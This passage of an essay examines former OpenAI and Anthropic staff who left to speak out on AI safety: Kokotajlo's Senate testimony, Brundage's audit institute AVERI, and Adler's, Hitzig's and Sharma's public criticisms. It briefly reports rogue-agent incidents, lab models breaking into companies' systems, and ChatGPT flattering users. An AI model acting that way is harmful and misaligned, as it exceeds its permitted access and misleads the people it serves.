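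METR publishes its measurements, so Kokotajlo didn't need a job at a lab to use them. This supports Brundage's view that public sources are good enough to judge how fast AI is advancing, though someone testing an unreleased model might have changed their forecast months earlier.

Leaving OpenAI let Kokotajlo say things in public that the company would hardly have allowed from an employee. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he recounts telling a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he had resigned partly to "speak more freely", and that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence. He wanted them to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from around half to, for example, 10 per cent. He also complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue agents, with just six days on OpenAI's premises.

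When Kokotajlo gave his five-minute talk, he had been away from OpenAI for almost two and a half years. To show how heavily researchers now rely on AI, he had to quote Dan Selsam, a researcher at the company, who had recently written in a public statement, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Kokotajlo disclosed nothing secret from his own time there, perhaps because he had nothing left worth disclosing, or because he was still keeping his promise.

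### Brundage's campaign for audits

Miles Brundage cofounded a think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and launched it publicly on 15 January 2026. He complained that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He wants independent auditors to check what frontier labs say about safety, using information the labs don't publish. AVERI plans to run only a few pilot audits. It mostly works out what an audit should involve and tries to persuade companies to accept one.

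He and more than 30 coauthors published a paper that sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, outsiders run some tests with limited access, much as they already do for the labs. The highest level would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on.

Brundage could probably have written much of this at OpenAI, where he proposed outside audits in a 2020 paper. But he would have found it harder to campaign for them there. *The Launch of AVERI* suggests a body that would supervise the auditors and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Brundage also talks to insurers, who could refuse to cover an AI company that hadn't had an audit. If an OpenAI employee had suggested this to insurers, his manager would soon have objected.

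Brundage can now criticise the law without anyone suspecting that he is lobbying for his employer. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, which he wrote with Rozenshtein in April 2026, discussed the weaknesses of California's SB 53 and the case for auditing whole companies instead of individual models. If he had called a safety law weak while he was OpenAI's policy adviser, some listeners would have wondered whether OpenAI wanted rules that would burden its smaller rivals.

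Eleven months after AVERI's launch, the White House announced that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). This is close to what Brundage had asked for. It is unclear whether AVERI influenced the plan, since models from several labs had meanwhile broken into real companies' systems, giving the government other reasons to act.

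### Adler, Hitzig and Sharma

Steven Adler turned to writing after four years at OpenAI, publishing a dozen posts in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, between April and August 2025. He argued that labs should monitor how they use AI internally, and that every frontier model should have a minimum testing period, so that a company wouldn't fall behind by being careful. He also ran his own tests of whether OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from flattering its users, and called the results "extremely weird".

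Anyone with an account could have run those tests, but leaving let Adler publish bad results about OpenAI's main product without asking the company's permission. He has been no less critical since, judging by an essay from early 2026 that Reletter lists as *Don't let OpenAI grade its own homework*.

He has also opposed the company in court. Labenz introduced him in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* as one of 12 former employees who had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that its nonprofit should stay in control. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would. Many others had pressed for this too, so the brief may have made little difference, but current staff would have taken a serious risk by signing it.

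Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February 2026. She left because of the company's plans to put ads in ChatGPT, not because of limits on what she could say, but she could not have published the essay and kept her job. She pointed out that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God, and argued that ads based on those conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. She wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I’d joined to help answer", as quoted in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

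The ads were public knowledge, so Hitzig's argument didn't depend on secrets. But it was difficult to make because it attacked a specific plan for making money while her employer was carrying it out. The researchers who backed Coxon seven months later, by contrast, mostly talked about AI in general.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in the same week as Hitzig. In a letter posted on X, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioterrorism and a "whole series of interconnected crises". He hoped to study poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", but also planned to become "invisible" for a while. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, though he named no decision at Anthropic that had gone wrong.

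Anthropic could probably have tolerated an employee posting most of that letter. Sharma may have used "courageous speech" to mean something closer to poetry than disclosure, and he owed nobody an exposé. But readers learned little from the letter about why the head of a safeguards team had left a lab known for its caution.

David Robinson said more when he left OpenAI that October. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quoted his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" when releasing frontier models. Readers have some reason to take his remark about trial and error seriously because he had seen how the company worked, even though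 the remark reveals no trade secret.

### Does leaving make a warning more believable?

Brundage hoped that leaving would make him less biased and that others would see him that way. He wrote that it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and he was sure that some bias had got into his analysis. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, given the money at stake.

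Credibility mattered to him because his view of politics had changed. He used to tell people that forecasting AI progress wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, since governments should do many of the same things whether AGI was near or far. He later decided that most policymakers wouldn't act unless they thought the matter was urgent. Someone had to convince them that it was, and a lab employee was badly placed to do so. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called frontier labs "lousy messengers" on safety but thought it would be foolish to ignore them.

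Resigning probably changes how others see someone faster than it changes that person's judgement. A former employee still has friends at the lab and often owns shares in it. Brundage expected that some people would still find him too sympathetic to industry, and that others would dismiss him because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI.

Someone who gives up money to speak is more convincing than someone who merely changes jobs, because a person who only wanted attention could get it for less. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is so expensive that people seldom take it unless they are sincere. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there vested.

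But a costly signal is evidence that the speaker is sincere, which is different from evidence that the speaker is right. In an invented example, 1,000 insiders issue warnings. Half believe what they say and half want attention. If 30 per cent of the believers and 2 per cent of the others give up a fortune to speak, that makes 150 sincere people and 10 insincere ones, so about 94 per cent of those who make the sacrifice are sincere.

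If half of insiders are sincere, and sincere insiders are right 40 per cent of the time and insincere ones 20 per cent, a warning from a random insider has a 30 per cent chance of being right. That rises to about 39 per cent if the insider has given up a fortune. Even a sacrifice so large that only sincere people would make it would raise the chance only to 40 per cent, because sincere people can be mistaken.

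Even 39 per cent may be too high. Among researchers who see the same test results, those who resign tend to be those who interpret them most gloomily, and the colleagues who stay may have better judgement. This concern applies less to Coxon's warning, because several senior people who stayed said they shared his fears.

A forecaster's track record is more useful for deciding whether to believe him. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. The group was grading its own work, but the predictions are public, so anyone who distrusts the grades can redo them.

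### What they gave up, and what they now have to gain

Besides losing access to inside information, Brundage gave up a job in which he had changed how OpenAI released its products. His teams started its programme of paying outsiders to try to make its models misbehave, and led the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. He could do this because he worked with the people who made the decisions.

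Colleagues can also lose out when someone leaves. OpenAI split up Brundage's AGI readiness team when he left. A researcher who had worked closely with him resigned soon afterwards, telling staff that she no longer saw a place at the company for that kind of work. Within a year, the economists from his group were complaining about publication limits. Brundage might not have been able to help them, but without him they had one fewer senior colleague to turn to who shared their frustration.

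People who leave can lose a lot of pay even if they keep all their vested equity. AVERI hoped to raise $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year, including rent and all other costs. The average OpenAI employee received more than three times that in shares alone in 2025. Kahn noted that the few people qualified to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

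None of the people in this section is known to have suffered much professionally. Brundage is a fellow at a think tank and advises the RAND Corporation and the research group Epoch AI, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*. But journalists mostly write about former employees who go on to do something prominent, so an engineer who left over safety and then struggled to find comparable work would probably never appear in a newspaper.

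Former employees also gain new reasons to say certain things. Kokotajlo's newsletter has more than 29,000 subscribers, and many would presumably lose interest if he decided that superintelligence was 50 years away. AVERI's donors believe in audits. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could check companies against, so it may profit if Brundage succeeds.

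Both men have taken steps to limit these pressures. Kokotajlo publishes his revisions whichever way they go. Brundage says that no single donor provides most of AVERI's money. OpenAI offered him funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones when he left, and the offer gave the company no right to review his work. He hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or appear to. OpenAI isn't on AVERI's published list of funders, though it and four other companies have offered credits.

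AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier labs, none of them executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. For someone like Ines, donating is a quieter way to support criticism of the industry than resigning.

Pressure from an employer usually makes people sound calmer than they are, while an audience can reward them for sounding more alarmed than they are. So listeners have reason to suspect that a lab employee is more worried than she admits, and that a former employee with a popular newsletter may be somewhat less certain than he sounds.

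### The case for staying

Brundage didn't encourage others to follow him out of OpenAI, which he thought was still one of the most useful places most people could work. He particularly recommended jobs in safety and security, but he thought people who made the models more capable could also do good if they used their influence to make the company more careful.

His own choice fits that advice, since he mostly wanted to write about policy. Someone who wants to fix a fault in a model before its release generally has to work for the company that owns it.

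When many cautious people leave a company, those who remain have less influence. Nolan reported that, according to Kokotajlo, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024. If OpenAI replaced them with people who worried less, the resignations may have made its decisions worse even as the public learned more about them. Critics outside the company also need people inside it, as Kokotajlo did when he quoted Selsam to the Senate.

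Whether staying does more good depends partly on where the danger comes from. If a lab is careless, an employee can catch mistakes and argue for better tests. But when Adler announced his departure, he described a "really bad equilibrium" in which even a lab that wanted to be responsible would have to speed up because others could cut corners. An employee who persuaded one lab to slow down would then achieve little unless its rivals slowed down too. Rules that bind every lab are easier to campaign for from outside, especially if the employee's own company opposes them.

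When LessWrong users debated in 2024 whether Kokotajlo should have signed and given the money away, nobody knew what he would do with his freedom. He used it to cowrite *AI 2027* and criticise OpenAI by name before the Senate. At first sight, that seems worth more than his $2 million of equity, which would have paid for roughly four years of one person's work at AVERI's planned costs.

The comparison makes his decision look better than it should, though. If he had signed, he could still have published forecasts that didn't criticise OpenAI, and the company released most former employees from their promises within weeks. He also kept the money. But he refused before he could know any of this, and he talked about it publicly, which helped draw attention to the exit terms. If his refusal made OpenAI drop them even a little sooner, it also gave hundreds of other former employees some freedom.
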